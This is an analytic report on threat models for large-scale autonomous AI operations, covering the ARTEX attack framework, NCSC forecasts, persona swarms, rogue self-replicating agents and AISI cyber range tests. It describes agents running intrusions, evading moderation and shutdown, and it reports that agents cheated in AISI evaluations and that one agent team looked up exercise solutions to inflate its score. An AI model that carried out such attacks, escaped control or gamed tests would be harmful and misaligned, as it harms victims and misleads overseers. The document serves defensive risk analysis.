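# Large-scale autonomous AI operations by many actors: threat models and the evidence for them

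## What an autonomous AI operation is and what a threat model must specify

An autonomous AI operation is an intrusion, a fraud or an influence campaign in which software agents built on language models do most of the work, while a person sets the goal and does little else. By late 2026, both criminals and state-linked spies were running intrusions in roughly this way. Attacks have always required skilled work. The main worry is that if software does that work, one person could attack many more victims and many more people could become attackers.

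In a case from the second half of 2026, an operator (the person or group that sets the agents' goal and gains from the result) gave ARTEX, a free program for automated attacks, a list of 292 targets connected with payment services and told its agents to steal cryptocurrency from them. Over four days, the agents produced 400,791 messages, reported 230 security findings and got into databases, but earned the operator nothing. They sometimes mistook a server's success reply for a successful theft. Researchers at the security company Check Point could trace the operation because the operator had left the control panel's database open to the internet. *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (IT-Online, 2026) reports that nobody prompted the agents again after the initial goals. *Program sam szuka otwartych drzwi w internecie* (Spider's Web, 2026), which retells the same research,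 adds that the operator let the system find further victims on its own after the first attempts brought in no money. The two accounts don't quite agree, because letting the agents choose victims is a human decision, and here it came after the initial goals. Much of the argument about how autonomous these attacks are depends on small decisions like that one.

### The parts

A language model takes in text and produces text, so by itself it can describe a break-in but can't carry one out. An agent is a language model with a goal and tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a program that scans for open machines. It takes an action, reads the result, and then chooses the next action. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) point out in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* that many failures of a bare model end with the text it produced, whereas an agent's output changes files and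 accounts, which then affect its next decision.

The loop also separates agents from older automation. A conventional vulnerability scanner crawls a website and flags anything that matches a list of known flaws. An agent can pick out the part of the site that looks promising, write a test for it and interpret the result. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) takes this contrast from robotics, where an assembly-line arm that makes the same weld a thousand times counts as automated but not autonomous.

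An attack framework is software that equips a model to carry out an intrusion. According to iTnews, ARTEX supplies a command shell, a shared record of discoveries and a planner that splits the intrusion into tasks. Like most frameworks, it has no model of its own, so the operator connects a commercial model or runs an open-weight one. Connecting a commercial model requires an API key, a secret string that lets software use a paid service on the key owner's account. An open-weight model's parameters can be downloaded by anyone and used outside its maker's monitoring. Most frameworks began as tools for penetration testing, the authorised attack on a system to find its weaknesses, so having one does not show what a person intends to do with it.

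A multi-agent system is a framework that runs several agents with divided roles, typically a planner that assigns tasks to workers. Such systems process a lot of text. Providers count and price model use in tokens, each roughly a short word. The security company CrowdStrike reported one intrusion in which ARTEX's planning agents alone read about 1.4 billion tokens.

### The stages of an operation

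An intruder starts with reconnaissance, finding out which machines, programs and people the target has. The intruder then gets in through a stolen password, a flaw the owner hasn't patched, or a zero-day, which is a flaw that attackers exploit before the software's maker has released a fix. From the first machine, the intruder moves through the network, collecting passwords and wider permissions, and then carries out the theft or damage. The payoff might be a ransom, a sale or, for an intelligence service, just reading what it took.

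Security analysts mostly use a finer list, the 14 "tactics" of the MITRE ATT&CK framework, which runs from reconnaissance to "exfiltration" and "impact". An operation can succeed at the early stages and still fail at the last one. The agents in the cryptocurrency operation got into databases and reported 230 findings, but the operator earned nothing.

Frauds and influence campaigns have parallel stages, but they exploit people's trust. The operator picks an audience, builds synthetic identities (false persons, or copies of real ones, made from generated text, images, voice or video and backed by accounts or documents), makes contact, and spends days or months becoming believable. The operator then asks for money or promotes a message. A fraud's operator can measure success by the money received, but an influence campaign aims to change what people think, which its operator may be no better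 at measuring than anyone else. The preparation can be large in scale. TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* mentions a contractor who was building a platform to manage over 100,000 accounts, with automated agents running thousands of invented personas.

### What a threat model must specify

A threat model describes who might do what to whom, in enough detail that it could turn out wrong. It specifies an actor and their motive, capability and resources, the target and its defenders, and what the actor would gain. "AI can hack" specifies only a capability, so it could describe either a bored student failing to break into a school's website or an intelligence service stealing everything on a ministry's mail servers.

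Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, show how much filling-in the blanks need. They define each scenario by actor, target and attack path; the strength of the defence follows from the target, and the motive from the actor and the path. They then estimate four quantities:

expected yearly harm = N × A × P × D

N is the number of actors who attempt this kind of attack, A is the number of attempts each makes in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and D is the damage when it does. The attacker has to complete every step, so P is the product of the chances of success at each one. Suppose an attack has six steps and the attacker completes each one 70% of the time (the numbers are invented). The attack succeeds about 12% of the time. If an AI tool makes one step certain to succeed, that rises only to 17%. If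 the tool raises all six steps to 90%, it rises to 53%.

That is one reason a benchmark score isn't a measure of risk. A benchmark usually measures roughly a single step, and the effect on the product depends on the other steps and on who is trying. The two benchmarks that Murray and colleagues use, for instance, don't test deceiving people, although several of their nine scenarios depend on it. The formula also shows why autonomy could matter without any gain in skill, because an operator whose agents make ten times as many attempts at the same P does ten times the expected harm. The actual increase would be slightly less, since the formula has no term for defenders who notice repeated attempts and patch the flaw.

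Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures. This seems reasonable, because human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one scenario, and language models simulating experts estimated it for the rest. The structure of the analysis seems more reliable than its figures.

### Five grades of autonomy

An agent's autonomy is distinct from its capability. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from Columbia University's Knight Institute, defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without its user's involvement. A very capable agent may have to ask permission before every action, and an agent that runs unattended may accomplish little. When judging an attack, it is useful to ask what the human still does.

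| Grade | The human's part | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Takes every action | A man asks a chatbot how a bank would word a warning, then writes and sends the false warning himself. |
| Directed execution | Sets each step, which the agent performs | A woman has an agent scan a firm's servers, reads the list, and tells it which server to try. |
| Supervised operation | Decides at a few points | An agent works its way into a hospital's network, then waits for a gang member to approve copying the records. |
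| Unattended stage | Has no part in at least one whole stage | A gang picks fifty web shops in the evening. Agents break into four overnight, and the gang sells the card numbers. |
| Unattended operation | Has no part between choice of target and payoff | Someone tells agents to make money. They find victims, steal from them and deliver the proceeds. |

Without such a scale, the same event gets contradictory descriptions. When Google published a threat report in November 2026, TechRadar covered it under a headline about the first fully autonomous cyberattack, while Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* treated such attacks as still to come. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), Google had found a server whose agents compared software before and after a patch, worked out the flaw,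 wrote an exploit and launched it with no human in the loop. This is an unattended stage, which goes beyond supervised operation but falls short of an unattended operation.

The share of the work done by AI doesn't determine an operation's grade of autonomy either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an AI developer's account of an intrusion in which AI did 80–90% of the work and people intervened only at critical decision points. That operation was still supervised because people intervened at those points.

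Human involvement can also be easy to overlook. Mayoral-Vilches cites XBOW, a penetration-testing system whose maker advertised it as needing "no human input", although the maker's own security staff had reviewed the findings before submitting them to a bug-bounty site, where companies pay for reports of flaws. He holds that a system is not fully autonomous if a person can veto the result at any point. He works for a firm that develops a competing system, but XBOW's maker acknowledged the review. The cryptocurrency operation had unattended stages, but the operator chose the first 292 targets, and the operation ended without a payoff.

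### Three measures of scale

"Large-scale" can mean that one operator attacks many targets, that many operators act independently, or that an operation runs for a long time without human help. A thousand people attacking one shop each and one person attacking a thousand shops produce the same number of attacks, but a single arrest would end only the one-person campaign. In the terms of Murray and colleagues, targets per operator are part of A, and the number of operators is N. Running time has no separate term, but it affects A because an operation that runs without human help isn't limited by the operator's working day.

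Targets are also easy to confuse with victims. CrowdStrike described a campaign in which a China-linked group targeted more than 200 organisations in less than two weeks. CrowdStrike confirmed activity inside nine of them.

### Four inputs and what they are supposed to remove

Teams of agents are supposed to save labour. The US Congressional Research Service reasons in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* that agents do tasks such as sorting through stolen data faster than people, which could let less sophisticated criminal groups, as well as states, attack on a large scale. But someone still has to check the agents' work, as in the case of the operator with 230 findings and no money.

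Free agent software and models are said to remove the need for skill. The FBI warned in November 2026 that ARTEX lets people "with minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against several targets at once, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*. How much skill the software replaces is less clear, since Google describes the flaws that these frameworks find and exploit as low in complexity. Check Point Research also found members of criminal forums exploring open-weight models to escape moderation and account bans and to keep their activity private.

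False identities are meant to get past trust barriers, such as a bank's identity check, a platform's limits on new accounts or a victim's caution. Amazon reported that attackers used live deepfakes against the identity checks of cryptocurrency exchanges. Sophos' *A double-edged bleeding edge* lists such deepfakes alongside voice cloning and face swapping in real-time fraud.

Attackers can buy services, ranging from stolen logins to model access, that are supposed to save them money and the work of building everything themselves. Google's analysts called the price of premium models and computing power one of the main barriers for attackers, as reported in Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). Some attackers avoid this expense through LLMjacking, the use of stolen accounts or keys to run language models at the victim's expense. Underground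 shops resell the access that the thieves don't use. Amazon described a campaign in which attackers used stolen keys to cover the cost of agents that searched for more keys.

### The evidence and its biases

Laboratory tests can be controlled and repeated, but they usually run on networks with no active defenders. They also favour autonomous systems by design. In *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), 39 of 47 offensive research systems were at the survey's Level 3, the highest any of them reached, often in sealed test environments. This count reflects what researchers choose to build and is weak evidence of what criminals use. Trials of deception on people tend to measure clicks or beliefs instead of losses, because the subjects have usually consented to a study and ethics rules stop the experimenter from taking their savings.

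Case reports describe real attacks, but only those that somebody caught and thought worth publishing. Careless operators are probably over-represented, since ARTEX leaves its name in file and account names. Data on banned accounts are also selective. Anthropic analysed 832 of the accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity, choosing those it knew enough about. An AI company also sees only how its own models are used, and Chinese models predominated on the ten exposed ARTEX panels that Check Point examined.

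Sensors record more activity but reveal less about it. A honeypot, a decoy system that attracts attackers and records what they do, mostly catches those who sweep the internet indiscriminately. Internet scans count machines, so they don't show how many people are operating them. The scanning company Censys found 1,465 hosts with an exposed ARTEX console. Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* explains that about 650 of them sat in two blocks of identical hosting, which leaves some 815 deployments that look distinct. UA.News' *More than 800 exposed systems with Artex tool found online* repeats a Censys researcher's acknowledgement that some of those may belong to authorised testers.

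Studies of underground markets record what criminal sellers advertise, which may be inaccurate. Cost estimates depend heavily on the assumed price per token. Check Point estimated that the model use in one operation, about 36 billion tokens, cost $700 to $1,500. At $0.10 per million tokens, the lowest resale rate TechRadar quotes, the same use would cost $3,600. Neither figure includes the operator's time.

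Nearly all of this evidence involves commercial interests. Security vendors gain when a threat looks both large and detectable, and Google promoted its own defence product in the same post as its November findings, which ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) reproduces. An AI company that reports misuse of its model advertises its vigilance and, less openly, the model's strength, but it also has reasons to keep quiet about the cases it missed. These interests don't make the reports false, but they do make a second source less useful if it only repeats the first. For example, the FBI's alert gave a figure of more than 1,600 exposed ARTEX consoles, but the news site The Record reports that this number came from Censys. If so, the alert doesn't independently confirm the scans.

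## The scenarios that were projected

In May 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the intelligence agency GCHQ that advises the country on cyber defence, published a forecast of how attackers will use AI. *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* judged the development of fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks "unlikely to 2027" and expected that skilled people would still have to be involved. On the scale shared by British government analysts, "unlikely" means a chance of about 25–35%. The assessment also warned that technical surprise was likely, which means about 55–75% on the same scale.

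How to read the forecast depends largely on the word "advanced", which the NCSC did not define. An attack run without human supervision on a badly maintained web shop probably wouldn't contradict the forecast.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 also described limits to autonomous attacks. Agents could do many of the single steps but couldn't reliably carry out a long attack with many stages. They ran irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had already done and failed to recover from simple errors unless a person stepped in. This argument had weakened by December 2026, when the UK's AI Security Institute reported that two models had broken into a simulated, hardened company network without help. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the NCSC's Peter Haigh cautioned that this did not prove that AI could reliably compromise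 any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team.

Most of the projected harm doesn't require that much autonomy, though. Of the six scenarios below, only the one about self-sustaining agents does.

### Acceleration of ordinary attacks

The NCSC's central forecast is that attackers will do what they already do, but faster and more often. The forecast dates back to January 2024, when the agency predicted in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* that AI would increase the volume and impact of attacks over the following two years.

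By May 2025, the NCSC was almost certain that attackers were using AI to research victims, look for vulnerabilities, write deceptive messages and basic malware, and sort through stolen data. If each task takes less time, the same people can attempt more attacks. None of this requires an agent, since a chatbot that only gives advice also saves time.

The NCSC worried most that attackers would exploit flaws before owners patched their systems. When a software maker releases a fix, it also helps attackers find the flaw, and every owner who hasn't installed the fix is exposed. The time between disclosure and exploitation had already shrunk to days, and the agency thought AI would almost certainly shorten it further by 2027. It expected a large proportion of systems to fall behind, creating a "digital divide" with those that kept up.

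The agency extended this forecast to 2028 in its annual review of November 2026. In the chapter *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), it judged that AI was unlikely to change what hostile actors want but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. Three weeks later it announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, 2026).

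The most useful sign would be a further fall in the number of days between the release of a fix and the first attacks on systems that haven't installed it. Incident counts are less useful because they also rise when more victims report attacks.

### Access for the low-skilled

Acceleration mostly helps existing attackers, but the NCSC also thought it highly likely that AI tools would let more people break into systems. In its 2025 account, skilled criminals get around the safeguards on AI models and on commercial penetration-testing products, then sell the result "as a service" to novice criminals, hackers for hire and hacktivists (who attack for political reasons).

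The agency expected these buyers to make modest gains "from a low base" and to use the tools for opportunistic information gathering and disruption. It thought that only highly capable states, with enough money, data and expertise, would get the full benefit of AI in advanced operations.

By November 2026 the NCSC was describing a cheaper route, in which attackers ran widely available attack frameworks on "cheap, capable open models" or on access from illegal resellers, so a novice didn't need a skilled criminal to package anything. But according to Martin, the agency also noted that the tools these agents use give the typical attacker no new capability. That fits acceleration better than this scenario, although a complete beginner may gain much more than the typical attacker.

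To confirm the scenario, investigators would have to find people who completed intrusions they couldn't have managed without AI agents. Victims' server logs are weak evidence of this, because a beginner with a good framework may leave the same traces as an expert using it. Arrests, leaked chats and the operator's own instructions to the agents are better evidence. A growing number of operators wouldn't confirm it, since experienced criminals also adopt free software.

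### One operator against many targets

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) make an economic argument about scale in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*. Their attacker wants money, has technical skill and is limited mainly by a shortage of human labour. They don't assume that the attacker has a state's resources or a new way to break encryption, or that the agents are expert hackers.

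Finding a flaw in an obscure hotel-booking program and writing an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it, may take as much work as doing the same for a program that a million companies run. Attackers have therefore concentrated on popular software and valuable victims, which has left the users of obscure programs fairly safe. The argument is that if agents greatly reduce the work of finding flaws, these neglected systems become worth attacking.

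Agents could also lower the cost of exploiting victims after a break-in. Criminals have relied on ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, partly because it works without any knowledge of the victim. Studying each company to find its most valuable secret used to cost too much. An agent could read the documents, pictures and recordings on each compromised machine and adapt the theft or extortion to what it finds, which would let an attacker tailor attacks to many victims.

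The attacker tries to maximise total profit across all victims, so the attacks can pay off even if most of them fail. If an attempt costs $2 and one in 500 brings in $5,000 (the numbers are invented), every $1,000 spent returns $5,000. Zhuo and colleagues conclude that failures and hallucinations don't meaningfully limit such an attacker.

That conclusion seems too strong. A low success rate is profitable only if some attempts succeed completely. If the agents fail at the same late step every time, more attempts produce more failures, which is roughly what happened to the ARTEX operator, who had 292 targets and no income. Zhuo and colleagues say such attacks are inevitable, which makes the research programme they are arguing for, on offensive agents for defenders, look more urgent. The reasoning about fixed costs holds up without that claim.

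The scenario has no projected date, but it depends on the price of running models continuing to fall and access to them continuing to spread. A sign of it would be one operator profiting from tailored attacks on many unrelated victims, including users of software that attackers used to ignore. A long target list wouldn't confirm it.

### Persona swarms

The NCSC's 2025 assessment leaves out influence operations. The main source for this scenario is a policy article in *Science*, *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2026), by Daniel Thilo Schroeder, Meeyoung Cha and colleagues. They define a swarm as a group of AI-controlled personas that keep their identities and memories over time, work towards a shared goal, vary what they write and adjust to how people respond, with little human oversight.

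The swarm first joins real communities and behaves like their other members. Its personas then introduce a message in different words and from apparently independent points of view. The operator's software learns which versions get a response. People often judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it. If enough personas agree, real members may believe that most of the community agrees, and some may change their views or stop expressing them. Schroeder and colleagues call this false impression of agreement "synthetic consensus".

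Older networks of fake accounts needed either many employees or a lot of copied text, and the copied text exposed them. Personas that vary their wording don't leave that clue, so investigators have to look for subtler ones, such as accounts that change subject together or share hosting.

The scenario depends on accounts that survive a platform's checks, personas that stay consistent for months, and an audience that takes notice. The last condition is the least certain. The number of fake accounts a platform removes doesn't measure their influence, because even a hundred thousand accounts have none if they mostly reply to one another. Confirming the scenario would require finding a coordinated swarm on a real platform and measuring a change in what real people believed or did.

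### Self-sustaining agents

Unlike the scenarios so far, the next one has no operator. *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) was published by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In it, AI agents escape human control, get money through work or crime, pay for computing power, run more copies of themselves and avoid being shut down. METR found no decisive barrier to such a population growing very large once agents were capable enough to start.

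In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) analyse an uncontrolled agent as intelligence analysts would a hostile group, asking what it would need and what traces it would leave. They drew on 14 interviews with specialists in security, investigations and AI safety. In their first threat model, an agent escapes its original environment and acquires resources by itself. In June 2026, they judged that existing systems had not fully demonstrated the necessary abilities but that the gap was closing quickly. In the second, an organisation deploys an agent legitimately and the agent gradually exceeds its intended limits, which requires no new ability. They consider this the nearer risk, although it doesn't involve an agent that pays for itself.

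The two works differ on what an escaped agent would need most. In METR's account, the agents have their own copies of a model and must find machines to run it on. Bollinger and colleagues think that theft of a model's parameters is becoming less central, because models increasingly do their hardest reasoning while they run, on the computers of a few large cloud providers. An agent that relies on those providers has to keep contacting them, so network traffic to the providers is the best place to look for it. A provider could also stop the agent by cancelling its API key. An agent that runs an open-weight model on its own machines would avoid being detected through this traffic or cut off by a provider, but it might have to use a weaker model.

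Bollinger and colleagues list 12 observable traces and rate each for feasibility and value. They rate unexpected copying across machines as highly valuable but hard to detect without a regulator's access to data. They give activity at an inhuman pace a low value because anyone can imitate it, and have more confidence in a mismatch between ability and goal, such as state-level technique used for a trivial goal. But a novice with a powerful attack framework would produce the same mismatch, so this trace can't distinguish the scenario of a self-sustaining agent from the one in which low-skilled people gain access to powerful tools.

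There was no confirmed incident to test any of the traces against. The British government has nonetheless committed £40 million to a National Agentic Security Unit that will monitor and respond to uncontrolled AI bots, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*. A long-running agent isn't enough to confirm the scenario, because an operator may be paying its bills. To confirm it, the agent would have to cover its own costs and survive an attempt to shut it down.

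### Mass disruption

In November 2026, the NCSC judged it highly likely that a ransomware attack on the UK's critical infrastructure, which includes power stations, airports and hospitals, would use AI-powered malware by 2028. The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* reports that the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, named China as the state best positioned to use AI against such targets. China has repeatedly denied such accusations.

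Others have slightly changed the wording of the forecast when repeating it. The trade association techUK, in its summary *NCSC Annual Review*, describes such an attack as "likely", which is a lower band on the official scale than the original forecast.

The forecast would also come true if something much smaller than mass disruption happened, such as a gang locking one hospital's files with malware that consulted a language model. Such malware already exists. According to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*, Ukrainian authorities identified LameHug, which used a model to generate its commands and was linked to a Russian state group.

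Another NCSC judgement is closer to the scenario. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* records a lecture in which Horne said that by 2028 attackers will likely use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale. The agency therefore considers the more serious of the two events less probable.

Mass disruption would begin with weaknesses that many organisations share. For instance, a single set of flaws, PHP2Shell, led the NCSC to send 110,000 notifications and alerts to UK organisations. Energy companies also still run equipment that was never designed to be connected to the internet. Agents would find such weaknesses faster than the owners could fix them. Zhuo and colleagues add that a neglected device or minor web service can let an intruder into more sensitive systems, and from there into other organisations.

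The scenario also requires an actor who wants to cause the disruption. A state with access to another country's power grid may prefer to save that access for a war, and a ransomware gang may not want the attention that follows a blackout. Long outages at several essential services at once would confirm the scenario if records also showed that AI agents did much of the work.

### The case against large change

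Attackers already succeed with simple methods. According to techUK's summary of the NCSC's review, most successful attacks on UK organisations still rely on known flaws, weak passwords and deception. ITPro reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations began with phishing, a remote-access service, a flaw in a public-facing application or misuse of a valid account. An agent that can invent new attacks adds little for criminals who can already get in with a stolen password.

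The NCSC's count of serious incidents hasn't followed the forecasts either. In the year to August 2026, it supported victims in 337 cases and rated 80 of them nationally significant, down from 429 and 204 in its previous annual review. This is weak evidence, because the year ended just before the rise that the agency says began in September, and the agency may have changed how it classifies incidents. But a reader of only the 2025 assessment would have expected the numbers to go up.

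A deeper objection is that labour may not be what limits attackers. Breaking in is only part of a crime for profit. A gang also has to negotiate with the victim, collect the payment, launder it and avoid arrest. The formula from Murray and colleagues, in which N actors each make A attempts that succeed with probability P, has no limit on how many successes criminals can use. With such a limit, K, it would look like this:

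profitable attacks per year = the smaller of N × A × P and K

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that gangs can collect from at most 2,000 victims a year and already break into 3,000 organisations. If agents increase the break-ins to 30,000, the gangs can still collect from only 2,000 victims, though they might choose richer ones.

One reply is that agents may also raise K, by reading the stolen files and handling the negotiations, though they can't so easily supply people who will risk prison to move the money. Another is that K matters much less to a saboteur, who doesn't need to collect anything. So the objection is much stronger against forecasts of a boom in profitable crime than against forecasts of disruption.

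The evidence about simple methods supports either side, depending on why some organisations haven't been attacked. Horne argues that flaws which owners have "tolerated for far too long" can now be found and exploited on a once unimaginable scale. Cheap agents will bring a large increase in attacks if many organisations with weak security have escaped because attackers didn't have time for them, but won't change much if those organisations had nothing worth stealing. The 88% figure can't settle this because it describes only organisations that suffered an incident. A shift in victims towards small organisations and users of obscure software would be much better evidence that a shortage of labour had limited attacks.

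Defenders can use the same models. The NCSC's Project DROMOS, which uses AI to look for flaws in government code, found hundreds of potential issues in its pilot. However, the agency saw only a remote chance that everyone would have AI for defence by 2027, so defensive AI may do little for organisations that are already behind.

### What would have to be true, and what would show it

| Scenario | Necessary conditions | Observable sign |
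|---|---|---|
| Acceleration of ordinary attacks | AI saves attackers time on common tasks, and many owners are slow to patch. | Attackers exploit flaws fewer days after a fix appears, using familiar methods. |
| Access for the low-skilled | Free or rented tools supply the missing skill, and the models inside them comply. | People with no evident skill complete intrusions that used to require an expert. |
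| One operator against many targets | The average attempt earns more than it costs, and checking results and collecting money keep pace with break-ins. | One operator profits from tailored attacks on many unrelated victims, including users of obscure software. |
| Persona swarms | Accounts survive platform checks, personas stay consistent for months, and real people take notice. | A coordinated swarm operates on a real platform, and people's beliefs or behaviour measurably change. |
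| Self-sustaining agents | Agents can obtain money and computing power, copy themselves and avoid shutdown. | An agent with no operator covers its own costs and survives an attempt to shut it down. |
| Mass disruption | Essential services share unpatched flaws, and a capable actor wants to cause outages. | Several essential services suffer long outages at once, and records show that agents did much of the work. |

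## Laboratory tests of agents that break into networks

A cyber range is a private network of virtual machines that imitates an organisation's computers, so that people or agents can attack it without harming anyone. Researchers have turned to ranges because the older tests, called capture-the-flag challenges, have become too easy for agents. Each challenge is one self-contained puzzle, such as a program with a hidden flaw, while an attack on a company takes dozens of steps in the right order across many machines.

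The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the best-documented tests. Designers of a test network, called a range, usually start by planning the attack. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, experts arrange machines, services and flaws into a chain that starts after the intruder has gained access to the network. The agent gets a goal, a machine with attack tools and a limit on tokens or hours.

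Some ranges count flags, short strings of text that the designers hide on the machines. Others count steps along the chain, or machines the agent fully controls. Booz Allen's *the offensive frontier ai as the attacker*, an index of models by a US consulting firm, bases its scores on network traffic and server logs rather than the model's own account of what it did. This is sensible because agents often misjudge their own success, and they also cheat. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

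In AISI's latest results, a "completed run" is one that no technical fault cut short. A model solves the range only if it reaches the goal, so a completed run can still be a failure.

### The December 2026 result

AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes three separate groups of Windows machines (corporate, management and research), with signed or encrypted internal traffic and automated protection software. The security company SpecterOps helped build the range, and the NCSC helped review its security design. Unlike in the earlier ranges, the designers planted no route to the goal, so an agent could succeed only by finding an unintended weakness.

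The agents started with no login details for the company's network and no instructions on how to reach their goal, which was to recover the stored, scrambled form of the chief administrator's password on the research machines. Recovering it would give them control of those machines.

On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had solved the range in every completed run. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished; an unrelated fault ended a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The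 "five hours" in some headlines refers to the fastest run, which cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

Twelve successes in twelve independent runs would put a model's true success rate on the Zero Energy network above about 78%, with 95% confidence. Repeating the test on this one network doesn't measure how many other networks the model could break into.

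Several conditions made the task easier. AISI had disabled the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks. The protection software ran automatically, but no person or AI investigated its alerts. A Windows feature that protects stored credentials was off because it didn't work well on the virtual machines. The systems also had no patches from September 2026 or later.

A misconfigured router also let the agents disguise their traffic as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The result is therefore weak evidence of whether the models could have got in from outside. The error doesn't fully explain the result, however, because GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed. AISI plans to test the next version from two starting positions, one outside the network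 and one inside.

AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That seems right for this range, where better supporting software, a larger budget or human guidance might all improve the models' performance. But the results are not a floor on the models' success against real companies, which might have someone monitoring their networks.

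### The pace since April

In April 2026, the best result was on a much weaker network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

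AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview did better within weeks. The newer version was also the first model to finish Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial control equipment.

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Range | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
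| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The ranges differ too much to treat these results as a single trend. Even the rise from three to six in ten could be chance. The clearest evidence of progress is that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on a range that its successors always solved.

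But going from no successes to all successes probably exaggerates the change in underlying skill. An agent that completes each of 32 steps 90% of the time finishes the whole attack only about 3% of the time, because the chances at each step multiply. At 99% per step, it finishes about 72% of the time. Real steps vary in difficulty and agents can retry them, but a modest gain in reliability can still take an agent from consistent failure to consistent success. The improvement looks less abrupt on a broader set of separate challenges. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the testing company Irregular with OpenAI, found that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

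AISI also estimates the length of the tasks that the best models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. They also came close to the limit of what the test can measure, because it has only six tasks of eight hours or more and none longer than twelve. The estimate can therefore show that progress sped up, but not by how much.

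### Do teams of agents beat single ones?

Attack frameworks such as ARTEX divide the work between a planner and its workers. This should help because a long intrusion produces more text than a model can use well at once, and a worker with one task has less to keep track of. Several workers can also explore different routes at the same time. But the planner may pass on the wrong information, and every extra agent uses more tokens.

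Zhu and colleagues showed in 2024 that a team of agents supervised by a planner could exploit zero-days, which in this case means flaws that nobody had described to the agents. Singer and colleagues, who studied multi-stage attacks in 2025, mostly changed the tools, giving the model a hand-picked set of actions so that it didn't have to write every low-level command. *AEGIS* (2026), a paper on planning attacks for defence exercises, lists constrained action sets as a limitation of such tests. If researchers choose the useful actions beforehand, an attack's success is partly due to their choices.

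In late 2025, researchers compared ARTEMIS, a multi-agent system for penetration testing, with ten human testers on a university network of about 8,000 machines. ARTEMIS outperformed nine of them, according to a summary in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026). This is good evidence that a team of agents can do useful work on a large, real network. It doesn't show that the team was necessary, because a single agent running the same model might also have outperformed them.

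Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 on Dante, a commercial training network with 15 machines and 27 flags. They compared three arrangements: one agent, several agents working separately, and a team with a shared communication channel. The main agent decided how many others to create. Each session lasted about eight hours.

The single agent captured 14 flags, and so did the agents working separately. The team reported 19, but it had looked up published solutions to the exercise. The researchers invalidated the run and could verify only 14 of its flags. The older Opus 4.5 captured 8 flags alone and 6 with several agents.

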